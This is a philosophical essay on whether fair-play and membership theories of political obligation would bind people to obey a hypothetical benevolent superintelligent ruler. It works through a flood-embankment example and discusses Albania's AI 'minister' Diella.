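# Fair play, membership and the duty to obey a nonhuman ruler

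## The duty to obey, and what a nonhuman ruler would change

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the laws of one's own polity because they are its laws. Philosophers have disputed since antiquity whether people have this duty and where it could come from, and no answer is now widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007). Two well-known answers base the duty on relationships between people. One is that people who share the burdens of a common enterprise owe each other fair dealing. The other is that membership of a community brings duties, much as membership of a family does. Philosophers developed both with human governments in mind. A superintelligence, meaning an artificial system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, might one day make, apply and enforce the law over human beings. Such a ruler need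 not share the people's burdens or belong to their community, and it is unclear whether people would then have a duty to obey under either theory.

T. H. Green apparently coined the term "political obligation" for lectures he gave at Oxford in 1879–80, but the problem goes back at least to Plato's *Crito*. In it Socrates, whom an Athenian jury condemned to death in 399 BCE, explains to a friend why he will not escape. He sketches several quite different arguments. He says that he has agreed to Athens's laws by living there so long. He also says that he owes the laws his birth and education, and that Athens may expect obedience from him as a father may from a child. He adds that escape would mistreat his fellow citizens, whose obedience to the laws has benefited him, and that a city cannot last if private individuals disregard its verdicts. Much of the later literature develops one or another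 of these arguments.

### A valley that floods

In a hypothetical river valley of 1,000 households, keeping the water out takes 8,000 days of work a year on the embankments, or 8 days per household, and the protection is worth 30 days of work to each. If every household does its share, each ends the year 22 days better off than it would be with no defences. But an embankment protects every house behind it, including the houses of people who did no work on it, so a household that stays at home keeps the whole 30 days' worth. If the other 999 split its 8 days between them, each works about four minutes more over the year, assuming 8-hour days.

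Suppose the valley's government passes a law requiring every household to work 8 days, on dates the government chooses, or pay a fine. Why should anyone obey?

One reason to obey is the fine, but this is a prudential reason, and its strength depends on the chance of being caught. If the fine equals 12 days' work and the chance of detection is even, the expected penalty is 6 days' work, so a household that thought only of itself would stay at home. Political obligation, by contrast, is supposed to hold even when nobody is watching.

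People also have moral reasons that do not depend on the law. People in the valley should not cut through the embankment, whether or not a statute forbids it, because doing so would drown their neighbours. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, the law in such cases at most adds a further reason to one that people already had. The work levy is different, because no moral principle sets the number of days at 8 or the date at the third of March, and one household's absence does no significant harm. If its members still act wrongly by staying at home, something other than harm must make it wrong.

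A legal obligation is different from a moral duty. Once the statute is in force, each household has a legal obligation to work, but this is only a fact about the valley's legal system. People under a tyranny have legal obligations too, and most theorists would deny that they have a moral duty to obey a tyrant's law merely because it is the law.

Legitimacy, a ruler's moral right to make and enforce laws, is easier to confuse with political obligation. Some writers treat the two as inseparable. Robert Paul Wolff, who denied that any existing state has authority over its citizens, defined authority as "the right to command, and correlatively, the right to be obeyed". But a ruler can have the right to enforce laws even if people have no duty to obey them. The valley's government might be justified in collecting fines, since without them the embankment would decay, even if an absentee who paid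 up had wronged nobody. Many of the sceptics known as philosophical anarchists hold roughly this view. They deny that people have a general duty to obey, but do not conclude that the state is unjustifiable or that anyone should try to bring it down. The same could be true under a nonhuman ruler, so an argument that it may govern does not establish that people must obey it.

The duty is also not absolute. A parent whose child falls ill on the third of March may rightly stay at home. Philosophers disagree about how the duty works in a person's reasoning. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that a law with authority excludes some of the considerations that people would otherwise weigh for themselves. On a rival view, the law is one weighty reason among others. Both views allow other reasons to override the duty.

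Raz's side of that dispute is clearly attractive when the ruler is a superintelligence. One explanation of how a ruler's say-so could create a duty is that the ruler has a justified claim to deference because it judges better than its subjects what they already have reason to do. A ruler that did judge better would have a strong claim, but that claim would rest on its competence, not on fairness or membership.

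### What a theory has to explain

Philosophers usually hold theories of political obligation to three tests, one of which is generality. The duty should cover the whole body of law and everyone who lives under it, or at least most of them, including households that voted against the levy or dislike the embankments. Raz thinks no existing state meets this standard, because the law has authority over only some people on some matters.

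A. John Simmons, the best-known critic of these theories, gave the test of particularity its standard form. The test is whether the duty ties people to their own polity. Suppose a poorer valley lies downstream, where 8 days of labour would save more lives. A general duty to do good would require the households to work there. Political obligation is supposed to require them to work on their own embankment instead, and a theory has to explain why.

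Another test is content-independence, an idea that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A duty to obey is content-independent if the fact that the law requires something is itself a reason to do it, whatever a person thinks of the thing required. If the government decides to build in stone and a household would have preferred clay, the household still has to carry stone. This test is more contested than the others. George Klosko, who defends a fairness theory, argued in 2011 that philosophers should drop it. Laura Valentini, in a 2018 response, argues that consent can ground a duty of this kind but fair play cannot. If Klosko is right, failing this test does not count against a theory.

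The word "political" in "political obligation" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the status of the person who has the duty, in which case political obligation concerns citizens and not tourists. Or it may refer to the body that claims obedience, in which case the theory has to cover everyone to whom that body's laws apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice favours different theories, since an appeal to membership explains the duties of citizens more easily than those of foreigners. Under a nonhuman ruler, there could be far more people covered by the laws than citizens. The ruler might claim authority over millions who have no say in its laws and are not its citizens in any ordinary sense. "Subject" is the safer word for them, as it covers anyone over whom a ruler claims authority, with or without a say.

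### Where the duty might come from

The oldest modern answer is that people bind themselves to obey a government by freely consenting to it, but few have ever done so. David Hume compared the supposed consent of those who merely stay in their country to that of a man carried aboard a ship asleep. A second answer is that people owe the state obedience out of gratitude for its benefits. Simmons objects that a benefactor has no special right to choose the form of repayment. A third answer is that everyone has a natural duty of justice to support just institutions, whether or not they belong to them or have benefited from them. But this duty seems to give people as much reason to support a just state abroad as their own.

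A nonhuman ruler poses little special difficulty for consent or natural duty. If people freely agreed to its government, their agreement would presumably count for as much as agreement to human government, and if its institutions were just, the natural duty would favour supporting them. The ruler's nature looks more troublesome for the other two theories. The fair-play principle of Hart and John Rawls holds that those who benefit from others' rule-governed sacrifices owe them a like sacrifice in return. Ronald Dworkin appeals instead to associative obligations, the unchosen duties that come with belonging to a group or relationship, such as a family. Both theories depend on how the parties are related, and they may not hold for a ruler outside that relation.

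It therefore matters to whom people owe their obedience. Some duties are directed, meaning that they are owed to someone in particular. If Anna promises Ben a day's help, she owes it to Ben, who may demand it and is wronged if she fails to come. Other duties are not directed. A person may have a duty to give to charity without owing the money to any one beggar. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher of joint commitment, bases her theory of political obligation on the difference between what morality requires of a person and what that person owes to someone. She takes political obligation to be something fellow members of a polity owe each other. Her account implies that people can owe obedience under coercion and to unjust laws, which many find hard to accept, but one can accept her distinction without accepting the rest of her account.

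Socrates left open to whom we owe the duty to obey, since he counted his friends, his country and the laws among those he would mistreat by escaping. This vagueness matters little under a human government, because the officials who write the levy have houses behind the embankment and work their own 8 days, so a household that stays at home cheats them along with everybody else. Under a nonhuman ruler, whether we owe obedience to the government and whether we owe it to our neighbours become separate questions. The households might have a real duty to keep the ruler's rules but owe it entirely to one another. It would also remain open whether the ruler's nature affected that duty, for instance by depriving the ruler of the standing to set the rules.

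### Albania's AI minister

No AI system rules a polity at the end of 2026. The closest case in name is Albania's Diella, an AI system that began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama brought it into his cabinet as a "minister". He promised that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption*, 2025), but the president's decree gave Rama himself direct responsibility for Diella (Tirana Times, 2025).

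Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant provisions. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges refused, so the decrees stand. But the judges also held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). They dismissed the case largely because it fell outside their jurisdiction. One of their grounds, according to the text in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), was that there was no constitutional office-holder whose appointment they could review. In the full reasoning, which followed on 9 November, the majority described Diella as a program without legal capacity, an instrument for processing data in procurement, according to Zëri's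 *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

Eight days later the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, and Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, still called Diella a minister. In the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama promises that technology will support every step while humans continue to make the decisions. But in the same speech he put the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids under Diella's "supervision", so it is not entirely clear how much humans will have left to decide. Work on the new electronic system was only about to start. For now, Albanian firms that follow the tender rules are obeying law that humans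 made and for which human officials answer. Whether people could have a duty to obey a nonhuman ruler is still a hypothetical, philosophical question.

### Three versions of the valley

Suppose, generously, that a superintelligence governs the valley and is benevolent and good at its job. We would learn little from imagining a cruel or incompetent ruler, since few philosophers think people have a duty to obey even a human ruler of that kind. The assumption still leaves open who bears the burdens.

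In case 1 the people do the work, while the ruler surveys the river, sets the levy at 8 days, draws up the rota and fines absentees. Only the author and enforcer of the rules has changed, so anyone who stays at home still leaves the labour to human neighbours.

In case 2 the ruler's machines do all 8,000 days of work, and each household still receives protection worth 30 days of work. The people's only sacrifice is to keep to certain restrictions, such as not building on the low ground or grazing animals on the embankment. For many of them this may be a small sacrifice.

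In case 3 the ruler has interests of its own and bears real burdens that set them back. For example, it might give up computing power that it wanted for another purpose. Whether an artificial system could have interests at all is disputed, but the case stipulates that this one does. The ruler then begins to resemble a neighbour who has put in the 8 days, and a household that breaks the rules may be taking advantage of the ruler as well as the other 999 households.

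## The fair-play principle as Hart and Rawls stated it

In a 1955 article on natural rights, translated into Portuguese as *Existem direitos naturais?* (2022), H. L. A. Hart argued that if there are any moral rights, everyone has an equal right to be free. Telling another adult what to do therefore needs a special justification, such as a promise that person has made. Hart thought political obligation came from what he called "mutuality of restrictions", and that philosophers had been wrong to treat such obligation as a kind of promise or consent.

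Hart held that when people run a joint enterprise by rules, and so limit their own freedom, those who have submitted to the rules when required gain "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Nobody needs to have promised anything. A household that has spent its 8 days on the embankment in March has a claim on the household whose turn comes in April. The claim belongs to the people who cooperate, not to the officials who enforce the rules. Hart adds in a footnote that obligations in his sense come from the relation between the parties and not from the character of the required act. This fits the work levy well, because its length and dates are arbitrary.

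### Six conditions

John Rawls gave a fuller definition in a 1964 essay, "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play", and used it to explain why citizens of a constitutional democracy should obey the law. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, compares the two statements closely. Together they contain six conditions:

1. There is an active scheme of cooperation. Hart adds that it must run according to rules, which Rawls's 1964 definition does not mention.
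2. The scheme is mutually beneficial. Rawls says this outright, and Simmons thinks Hart took it for granted.
3. The scheme is just. Only Rawls requires this.
4. Cooperation takes a sacrifice from each person, or at least restricts each person's liberty.
5. Someone who does not cooperate can still share in the benefits. Hart clearly has this in mind, but only Rawls spells it out. Rawls also supposes that the benefits depend on everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperating.
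6. The person has accepted the benefits. For Hart it is enough to have received them.

When all six hold, Rawls concludes, the person has a duty to do their part and not to take advantage of the free benefits.

Most of the conditions exclude cases in which it would be odd to demand a contribution. If one landowner builds a wall for private reasons and it happens to shelter the house next door, there is no scheme, and the neighbour owes nothing. The requirement of mutual benefit protects people who would lose by taking part. A house halfway up the hill might get protection worth only 5 days' work, and would lose 3 days by doing its 8. The sacrifice condition matters because a free rider fails to match the sacrifice others make. If the households kept the embankment firm just by strolling along it for pleasure, an absentee would have no sacrifice to match. The fifth condition describes the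 temptation to free ride, since nobody could do so if the water could be let in on absentees alone. The acceptance condition stops people from imposing obligations on others, although it is disputed whether anyone can "accept" protection they cannot decline.

Simmons sees no good reason for Hart to insist on rules, since people might share burdens fairly without setting rules in advance. He may be right about small schemes, but a theory of political obligation has to explain a duty to obey laws, so it must include rules anyway.

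### One household stays at home

Case 1, in which people do the work under the superintelligence's rules, meets several of the conditions. Each household gives up 8 days for protection worth 30 days, and absentees get the same protection.

It is less obvious that there is an active scheme of cooperation. Simmons holds that there is no such scheme where people have no common purpose and no awareness of cooperating, and the households may merely be obeying orders. But the fine is too small to make a selfish household turn up, so if 999 households do, most of them presumably have some other motive. It could be habit or awe of the ruler, but it could also be a sense of doing their share alongside the neighbours.

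Now suppose that one of the thousand households stays at home. It saves 8 days of work that year, and each of the others needs about four extra minutes to make up the work it missed.

The absentee wrongs its neighbours partly because it still enjoys the embankment. The extra four minutes of work for each neighbour do not fully explain the wrong. If the household had moved out of the valley, the others would have had the same 8 days to make up and the same four minutes each, but no grounds for complaint. Being 30 days better off is not wrong in itself either. If a natural ridge kept the river out, every household would have that benefit without working for it, and nobody would be cheated.

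The absentee's extra 8 days are unfairly gained, since they are worth having only because the other households did not stay at home too. If all 1,000 had done so, there would be no embankment and nobody would gain anything. Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake*, quotes Garrett Cullity's good statement of this point, that free riders claim a privilege for themselves while "depending on the renunciation of that privilege by the others".

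This account of the wrong concerns the 1,000 households, 999 of which worked, and not the ruler. It would be the same if a human engineer had drawn up the rota.

The justice condition is harder to satisfy. In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls counts an institution as just only if it satisfies his two principles of justice, one of which guarantees equal basic liberties. Case 1 offers equal protection for equal work, which would be enough only if justice were just a matter of dividing benefits and burdens. Rawls adds that nobody can have an obligation to "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government" (Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition). A ruler that nobody chose and nobody can remove is autocratic. It need not be arbitrary, so the quoted phrase may not exclude every such ruler, but the requirement of equal liberties probably excludes most of the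 rest. On Rawls's terms, the households in case 1 may therefore owe nothing under the fair-play principle, even though the absentee seems to be cheating its neighbours. This could be a reason to doubt either that the ruler may set the levy or that the justice condition is correct.

### Fair play within unjust schemes

Simmons doubts the condition that the institution must be just, and complains that Rawls barely defends it beyond comparing consent to unjust institutions with promises made under extortion. Simmons replies that extorted promises fail to bind because people do not make them freely, but a person can freely accept benefits from an unjust institution.

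Simmons then constructs two better arguments on Rawls's behalf. One is that we cannot have obligations to support schemes with immoral purposes. He answers that fair play seems to have some force even among criminals. If four burglars take the risks and a fifth stays in bed but takes a cut, the fifth has cheated the others. The plan's wickedness gives all five a reason to abandon it, and that reason may well outweigh the obligation of fair play, but it does not show that the fifth owed the others nothing.

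The other argument is that nobody should have to carry a full share of the burdens for less than a full share of the benefits. Simmons agrees, but points out that this proves much less than Rawls needs. Suppose the embankment is low along one stretch, so that 100 of the 1,000 households get protection worth 6 days instead of 30, while the levy still takes 8 days from every household. Those 100 have a serious complaint. But if the unfairness to them makes the scheme unjust, Rawls's condition also releases the other 900, even though they are getting everything they were due.

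Simmons prefers to make the burdens proportional to the benefits. The protection is now worth 27,600 days in total and takes 8,000 days of work, so each household would owe 0.29 days of work for each day its protection is worth. That comes to about 8.7 days for each of the 900 better-protected households and 1.7 days for each of the other 100. The 900 still have a duty, somewhat heavier than before. If the injustice is bad enough, reasons to oppose the scheme may override that duty.

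Simmons thinks the scheme can fairly ask 1.7 days of people it treats badly, because they can avoid the obligation by refusing the benefits. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, also thinks the justice condition is too restrictive, for the similar reason that people who have already accepted the benefits can hardly complain about fairness to avoid contributing. He uses the point against Simmons too, arguing that if I took the benefits knowing what I would have to contribute, it is too late to dispute my fair share.

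Both replies assume that people had a chance to refuse. Households behind an embankment had no such chance, so some requirement of fair treatment seems hard to give up in their case. But Simmons's example of the unaffected majority is convincing, and the requirement should probably apply to each person separately. If a nonhuman ruler treated some subjects unfairly, then, the rest would not automatically be released from their obligations to one another.

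### When half the work would do

Simmons also rejects Rawls's supposition that the benefits depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although half of the members could water theirs without lowering it. The ban is inefficient, but he argues that once it is in place, a member who secretly waters while the others hold back is no more justified than if just a few sprinklers would have ruined the pressure. Simmons offers this as a counterexample to M. B. E. Smith's 1973 claim that failing to cooperate is unfair only if it deprives somebody of benefits, since the secret waterer deprives nobody but still takes advantage of people acting in good faith.

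Not everyone shares this reaction. Richard Arneson, who has defended the fair-play principle since the 1980s, usually has in mind schemes in which each contribution helps, such as farmers taking turns to watch for bandits. But in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, Arneson (2011) holds that it is not unfair to skip a sacrifice that does nobody any good. His example is an inefficient scheme of water rationing.

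Suppose that 4,000 days of work would hold back the river just as well as 8,000. An absentee household then does not burden its neighbours, provided that they do not make up its 8 days. Arneson would say that it does no wrong, and Simmons would say that it does. Simmons has a point, because the spare time is itself a benefit. There are four days of it for every household, and the absentee has taken eight. But it would be hard to criticise a household that quietly did 4 days and went home, which suggests that people do not owe each other useless work as such. Rawls offered his conditions as sufficient for a duty of fair play, so he did not have to deny that the duty could arise when fewer people were needed. Koltonski also reports that Rawls thought it unfair to disobey the law for one's own advantage even where this does no harm.

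The disagreement could matter a good deal under a very capable ruler, because the better its machines became at mending embankments, the less of the people's work would be needed.

### Rawls changes his mind

By 1971 Rawls no longer thought that fair play could explain most people's duty to obey. He kept the principle in much the same form, and it still required voluntary acceptance, but he wrote that there is "no political obligation, strictly speaking, for citizens generally". By "obligation" he meant only requirements that people bring on themselves by something they do. He still believed that citizens of a reasonably just society ought to obey its laws, but he based this on the natural duty of justice, which applies whether or not a person has accepted anything.

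Rawls's main difficulty was saying in what sense people voluntarily accept the benefits of a political system they were born into. Taking a job in government or joining a club is plainly voluntary, but a child who grows up behind the embankment has not done anything that looks like accepting it.

His second reason concerned trust. Many people are willing to do their share only if they expect others to do theirs. If each person's duty depended on what that person had accepted, the households would have to wonder which of their neighbours had a duty. Confidence would weaken, and the government might have to rely more on force. A simple duty that covers everyone avoids this. Rawls therefore gave fair play a smaller role, as the source of an additional obligation for those who hold public office or have done well out of the system. If a superintelligence held all the offices, even fewer people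 would have that obligation.

The argument about trust is a reason to want a natural duty of justice, but it does not rule out obligations of fair play, since Rawls says people can have both. Only the difficulty over acceptance removes the ordinary citizen's obligation, and Hart's version of the principle never required acceptance.

### Arneson's version

Arneson, who partly follows Hart, restated the principle in his chapter *Paternalism and the principle of fairness* (2013). *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties* (Finley 2021) quotes the new wording in full. As before, people engage in a just and mutually advantageous venture according to rules, and those who have restrained their liberty have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. But Arneson makes three changes.

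He limits the principle to benefits that are "non-excludable", meaning that if one person in the area has them, it is not feasible to keep them from the others. He explains in his 2011 notes that if the cooperators could have asked for an agreement first and did not, what they provide is a gift, and they cannot demand a contribution for it afterwards.

He also drops the requirement that people accept the benefits where these are "non-optional", meaning that nobody in the area can avoid them. Where people can take or leave a benefit, only those who take it owe anything. This is meant to answer the difficulty that Rawls could not overcome, but Simmons rejects the answer.

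Finally, Arneson claims the duty "at least" for cases in which failing to cooperate would burden those who do. That covers the valley, where the absentee leaves 8 days of work to the others, or four minutes each. This extra work could not explain the wrong by itself, but on Arneson's version it helps to establish it. By saying "at least", Arneson leaves open whether the duty also covers the lawn-waterer.

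The embankment protects every house behind it, so no household there can be excluded from the protection or decline it. On Arneson's version of the principle, if case 1 counts as just, every household that gains more than it gives therefore owes its 8 days, including one that voted against the embankment and still says it would rather risk a flood.

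## Benefits that nobody can refuse

The household that voted against the embankment could appeal to Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who denied that people can put others under an obligation simply by doing them good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that some of your neighbours find a public address system and decide to entertain the neighbourhood. They post a list that assigns you and 364 other adults one day each to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. Other people take their turns for 138 days, and you sometimes open a window and enjoy listening. When your day arrives, you would rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day for a year of them. Nozick argues that you have no obligation to take your turn.

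In a passage that Simmons discusses, Nozick concludes that one cannot "just act so as to give people benefits and then demand (or seize) payment", and that groups cannot do so either. Few readers disagree. If Nozick is right, the fair-play principle cannot replace consent.

The example proves less than this, because as Nozick describes it, you would lose by taking part. The scheme is therefore not mutually beneficial, and you would owe nothing under Rawls's definition either. (Koltonski is unusual in holding that people can owe a share in a scheme that brings them no net benefit.) Nozick saw this difficulty and suggested adding a condition that each person must gain more from the scheme than they lose by doing their share. He still thought it wrong to ask as much of someone who barely gains as of those who value the broadcasts highly. Simmons's proportional shares could meet this objection.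 For example, you might owe an hour of broadcasting and the enthusiasts a day and a half.

The case is harder if the year's broadcasts are worth two days to you. You would then gain a day by taking part, so a bad bargain cannot explain why it still seems odd that your neighbours could conscript you by putting up loudspeakers.

### Accepting and merely receiving

Simmons's explanation is that you are a bystander to a scheme other people have built around you, and only participants owe anything. A person becomes a participant by accepting the scheme's benefits, which takes more than receiving them. Suppose a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects them with an experimental drug that greatly increases their strength and intelligence. The victim has received a benefit without accepting it.

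Another of Simmons's characters, Jones, does accept a benefit. The tap water in Nozick's neighbourhood has turned yellow and tastes bad, so the residents vote at a meeting to dig a public well, which they will pay for and maintain. Jones opposes the plan, says that nothing could make him consent to it, and contributes nothing. Once his neighbours have clean water, he envies them and takes some from the well every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. Jones seems to owe a contribution, and consent cannot explain why, because he explicitly refused it. The example therefore also answers the suspicion that fair play is only consent under another name.

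On Simmons's definition, people accept a benefit if they try to get it and succeed, as Jones did, or if they take it willingly and knowingly. People receive the protection of an army or a police patrol without trying, and could avoid it only by moving away. Simmons calls such benefits "open", and contrasts them with "readily available" ones, such as the special protection that a frightened householder can request from the police. People can accept an open benefit only by taking it willingly and knowingly. They must not regard it as forced on them, they must think it worth what they must give in return, and they must understand that it comes from a cooperative scheme.

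Simmons doubts that many citizens meet these conditions. Some hardly notice what government does for them. Others think taxes are too high or the laws too intrusive, and many suppose they are buying services from a central authority. Since most benefits of government are open, this view implies that fair play binds very few people, and perhaps nobody.

One could loosen the idea of acceptance. Richard Dagger argues, as Klosko reports in *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law*, that citizens accept the state's benefits when they use its roads and communications without constraint or duress. This may work for roads, but a household behind an embankment stays dry without using the embankment in any comparable way.

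Simmons admits that his view conflicts with common feelings about free riders. He imagines Willie, a tenant who enjoys the tidy gardens his neighbours maintain but will not give up his spare time to help. Most people would call Willie a free rider. Simmons compares him with Sam, a salesman who works in the same streets eight hours a day and enjoys them just as much. It would be laughable to demand gardening from Sam, so Simmons concludes that Willie owes nothing either. But Simmons also says that Willie would rather live in an ugly neighbourhood than do the work. The bargain is bad for him, as it was for Nozick's neighbour, and this alone could explain why he owes nothing. If the gardens were worth more to Willie than his spare time, he would look much more like Jones. Simmons could agree, since Willie might then be taking the benefit willingly.

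Finley infers that the real dispute is about when a benefit is worth the burden to the person who gets it. Finley thinks knowledge of a scheme matters mainly for enforcement. Sending debt collectors to people who have never heard of the scheme would terrorise them, but the organisers can usually solve this by explaining the scheme to them. If a nonhuman ruler got the credit for an embankment that people had built, many of those who benefit might not know about the scheme behind it, but the ruler could inform them by publishing the rota.

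### Klosko's indispensable goods

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, explains Nozick's example differently. Broadcasts are trivial, and people can easily do without them. Klosko argues that when people cannot do without a good, receiving it is enough to create an obligation.

Klosko starts from the claim that some public goods are necessary for an acceptable life, whatever a person's plans. He lists only physical security, protection from a hostile environment and the satisfaction of basic bodily needs. It is hard to dispute that most people need these, and Klosko allows for exceptions. Someone in the house halfway up the hill, which the river barely threatens, could be one.

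People need these goods so badly that Klosko presumes they would accept burdens to get them. A scheme that provides them can still demand too much, so he also requires that its benefits clearly outweigh its burdens for the typical member and that it distributes both fairly. The Melians' freedom was at stake when Athens threatened their island with an army they could not hope to beat, but Klosko does not think that a citizen had to join the defence. The embankment passes easily because it requires 8 days' work and provides protection worth 30.

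Klosko agrees with Nozick that people should normally decide for themselves whether to take on burdens. If the providers can withhold a good, they can respect this by leaving out anyone who declines. But if the good reaches everyone and nobody can do without it, Klosko holds, more controversially, that its importance overrides the right to choose. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its people. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, but one of them would rather go about his business and does not serve, while the others keep him alive. He looks like a free rider even though he never joined anything. Cullity likewise argues that it can be unfair to refuse to pay for goods one never asked for.

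Klosko has since described a case that seems to count against him. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Beth will die without a kidney transplant, but she refuses one from a consortium whose members agree to donate organs to each other. The doctors sedate her and operate anyway. Klosko says that Beth owes the consortium nothing, even though the benefit she received is as valuable as her life. Why, then, should the man who avoids military service owe anything?

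Klosko answers that a refusal is weaker evidence when it makes no difference to what a person gets. If Beth wanted the kidney, knew that the doctors would operate regardless, and refused only to escape the obligation, she would still owe something. Everyone behind the embankment could refuse for the same reason, since it would protect them anyway. Klosko therefore asks people who reject an indispensable public good to explain how they would manage without it. A pacifist who would sincerely rather face invasion than accept a violent defence might pass this test, but someone who proposes to replace the American armed forces with a Glock pistol would not.

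This is a sensible way to catch insincere refusals, but it does not fully justify overriding sincere ones. Beth may refuse the kidney for a foolish reason and still owe nothing, while a household that sincerely but foolishly believes the river will never flood has to work its 8 days. Klosko suspects that people often come to hold such beliefs because they are convenient, which is surely true of some. Finley's reason is better: a few refusers should not be able to stop everyone else from running a scheme. But one household's refusal does not stop the other 999. It adds about four minutes of work for each of them. Klosko's argument is convincing for the great majority who want the good, but much less so for the few who sincerely do not.

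Simmons and others also object that if what matters is that people desperately need these goods, the duty to contribute may come entirely from a natural duty to help supply them, and not from fairness. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, replies with two cases. Anne lives under the protection of a community's defences, Ben lives outside them, and neither contributes. A general duty to supply vital goods would give the community the same complaint against both, but its complaint against Anne seems much stronger. This shows that receiving the benefit matters, but not that receiving it unwillingly is enough to create a duty, since Anne presumably wants to be defended.

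### What the alternative was worth

People may want a good and still object to how they get it. In a 2001 essay that Finley examines, Simmons describes a village whose wells are running dry. Will is about to dig a deeper well for his family. The day before he can start, the other villagers dig a trench to bring in river water, and they run it through the only place where he could have dug. Will now has fresh water, which is indispensable, but Simmons denies that Will takes unfair advantage by refusing to contribute, unless he prefers the trench to providing for himself.

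Finley replies that Simmons has exaggerated Will's opportunity cost, meaning the value of the alternative he lost. Suppose fresh water from any source is worth 50 units to Will, and getting it from his own well would add another 50, while getting it from the trench adds 25. The well would then have been worth 100 and the trench is worth 75. Since the trench has not deprived Will of water, Finley subtracts from the 75 only the 25 units by which the well was better, leaving a benefit of 50. The other villagers prefer the trench and get 100, so if they each contribute 2 units to its upkeep, Will owes 1. Finley says that "reluctant beneficiaries" like Will owe a reduced share, while "reluctant recipients", who would rather go without the good altogether, owe nothing.

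The figure of 50 is hard to defend. Will is 75 units better off than he would be with no water, and 25 units worse off than he would be with his own well, before counting the labour of digging it. Neither comparison gives 50, and Finley concedes that deciding which one is right is a pressing problem.

If the villagers took away an alternative that Will was about to use, it seems fair to compare the trench with that alternative, costs included. A private well might take 40 units to dig and maintain, leaving him with 60. The trench leaves him with 74 after his contribution, so he gains 14 even by this stricter standard. Finley's conclusion would then still hold, but for a different reason. The embankment is also better than a private alternative. If a household could ring its own house with a bank for 20 days' work a year, it would end up 10 days better off, compared with 22 under the levy.

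### Very large benefits from an unwanted ruler

Nozick, Simmons, Klosko and Finley make these arguments about human schemes, and this report's conclusions about a nonhuman ruler go beyond what they say.

Suppose that a superintelligence prevents floods and most disease and makes everyone richer, so that each household receives benefits worth 300 days' work a year and still gives only 8. (Whether benefits that require no sacrifice from the provider can create duties of fair play is a separate question.) The size of these benefits cannot by itself create a duty to obey. The mad doctor's victim and Beth both receive enormous benefits and owe nothing. Klosko denies that a large number of dispensable goods add up to an indispensable one, because making people contribute to many things they could do without infringes their liberty more than making them contribute to one. A large benefit makes it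 easier to show that a scheme is worth what people contribute, but someone who could have done without the benefit can still object to being made to contribute.

Large benefits could also make Klosko's theory too permissive. He allows a scheme that already supplies indispensable goods to add dispensable ones, and holds that people must then contribute to the whole package unless it has become unfair or its burdens on them outweigh its benefits. Under most governments, that leaves limited room for extras. A ruler that supplied 300 days' worth of benefits could add 200 days a year of compulsory choir practice, and each household would still come out 92 days ahead. Klosko would insist on a fair procedure for choosing the extras, and in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (2025) he favours a democratic one, but the comparison of total burdens and benefits would not rule out the choir. He judges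 the package as a whole partly because the burdens of different goods are usually hard to separate. A superintelligence could presumably keep separate accounts, so each addition should need its own justification.

The ruler might also change what people need over time. If farms, hospitals and water supplies all came to depend on it, its services could become indispensable to people whose grandparents had managed without them. It would be perverse if a ruler could create duties by making people helpless, so Klosko's argument should probably exclude needs that the ruler created by closing off the alternatives, as the villagers did to Will.

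Most people who never wanted the ruler are probably not in the position of Nozick's neighbour, because they would still want to stay dry. They resemble Will, who wanted water but not the trench. Suppose that human officials would manage the embankment less well, so that the same 8 days' work produced protection worth 24 days instead of 30. A household might reasonably prefer this, and could easily explain how it would manage without the ruler, but would find it much harder to explain how it would manage if nobody worked on the embankment. Disliking the ruler therefore does not by itself release a household in case 1 from sharing the work. Will also has a grievance that the household lacks, because the people who want his contribution blocked his well. The household's neighbours have taken nothing from it, unless they installed the ruler.

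Simmons would give the dislike more weight, because he thinks that how people get a good affects whether it benefits them on balance. A household that minds living under the ruler as much as it would mind 25 extra days' work is 3 days worse off under the whole arrangement. If it would sincerely rather have the floods, it is like Nozick's neighbour, and on Simmons's view it owes nothing. Klosko could also release it from the duty to obey if its objection came from a deep religious or moral conviction, though it might still have a duty to obey laws that supplied other goods.

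### Letting people opt out

A very capable ruler might be able to protect some households and not others. Suppose it could fit each house with its own floodgates, at trivial cost, and leave them open for any household that declined protection, without harming the houses next door. Protection would then be like the water in Jones's well. Klosko's reason for overriding people's choice would no longer apply, since he thinks people should decide for themselves about any good that providers can withhold, even one they need to survive. Finley goes further and holds that receiving a public good creates no duty if the scheme could just as well have made it optional. Human governments often have no practical way to offer the choice, but this would be true of a superintelligence less often. If it imposed benefits that it could easily have made optional, neither Klosko nor Finley would give it grounds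 for claiming that people were bound because they had received them.

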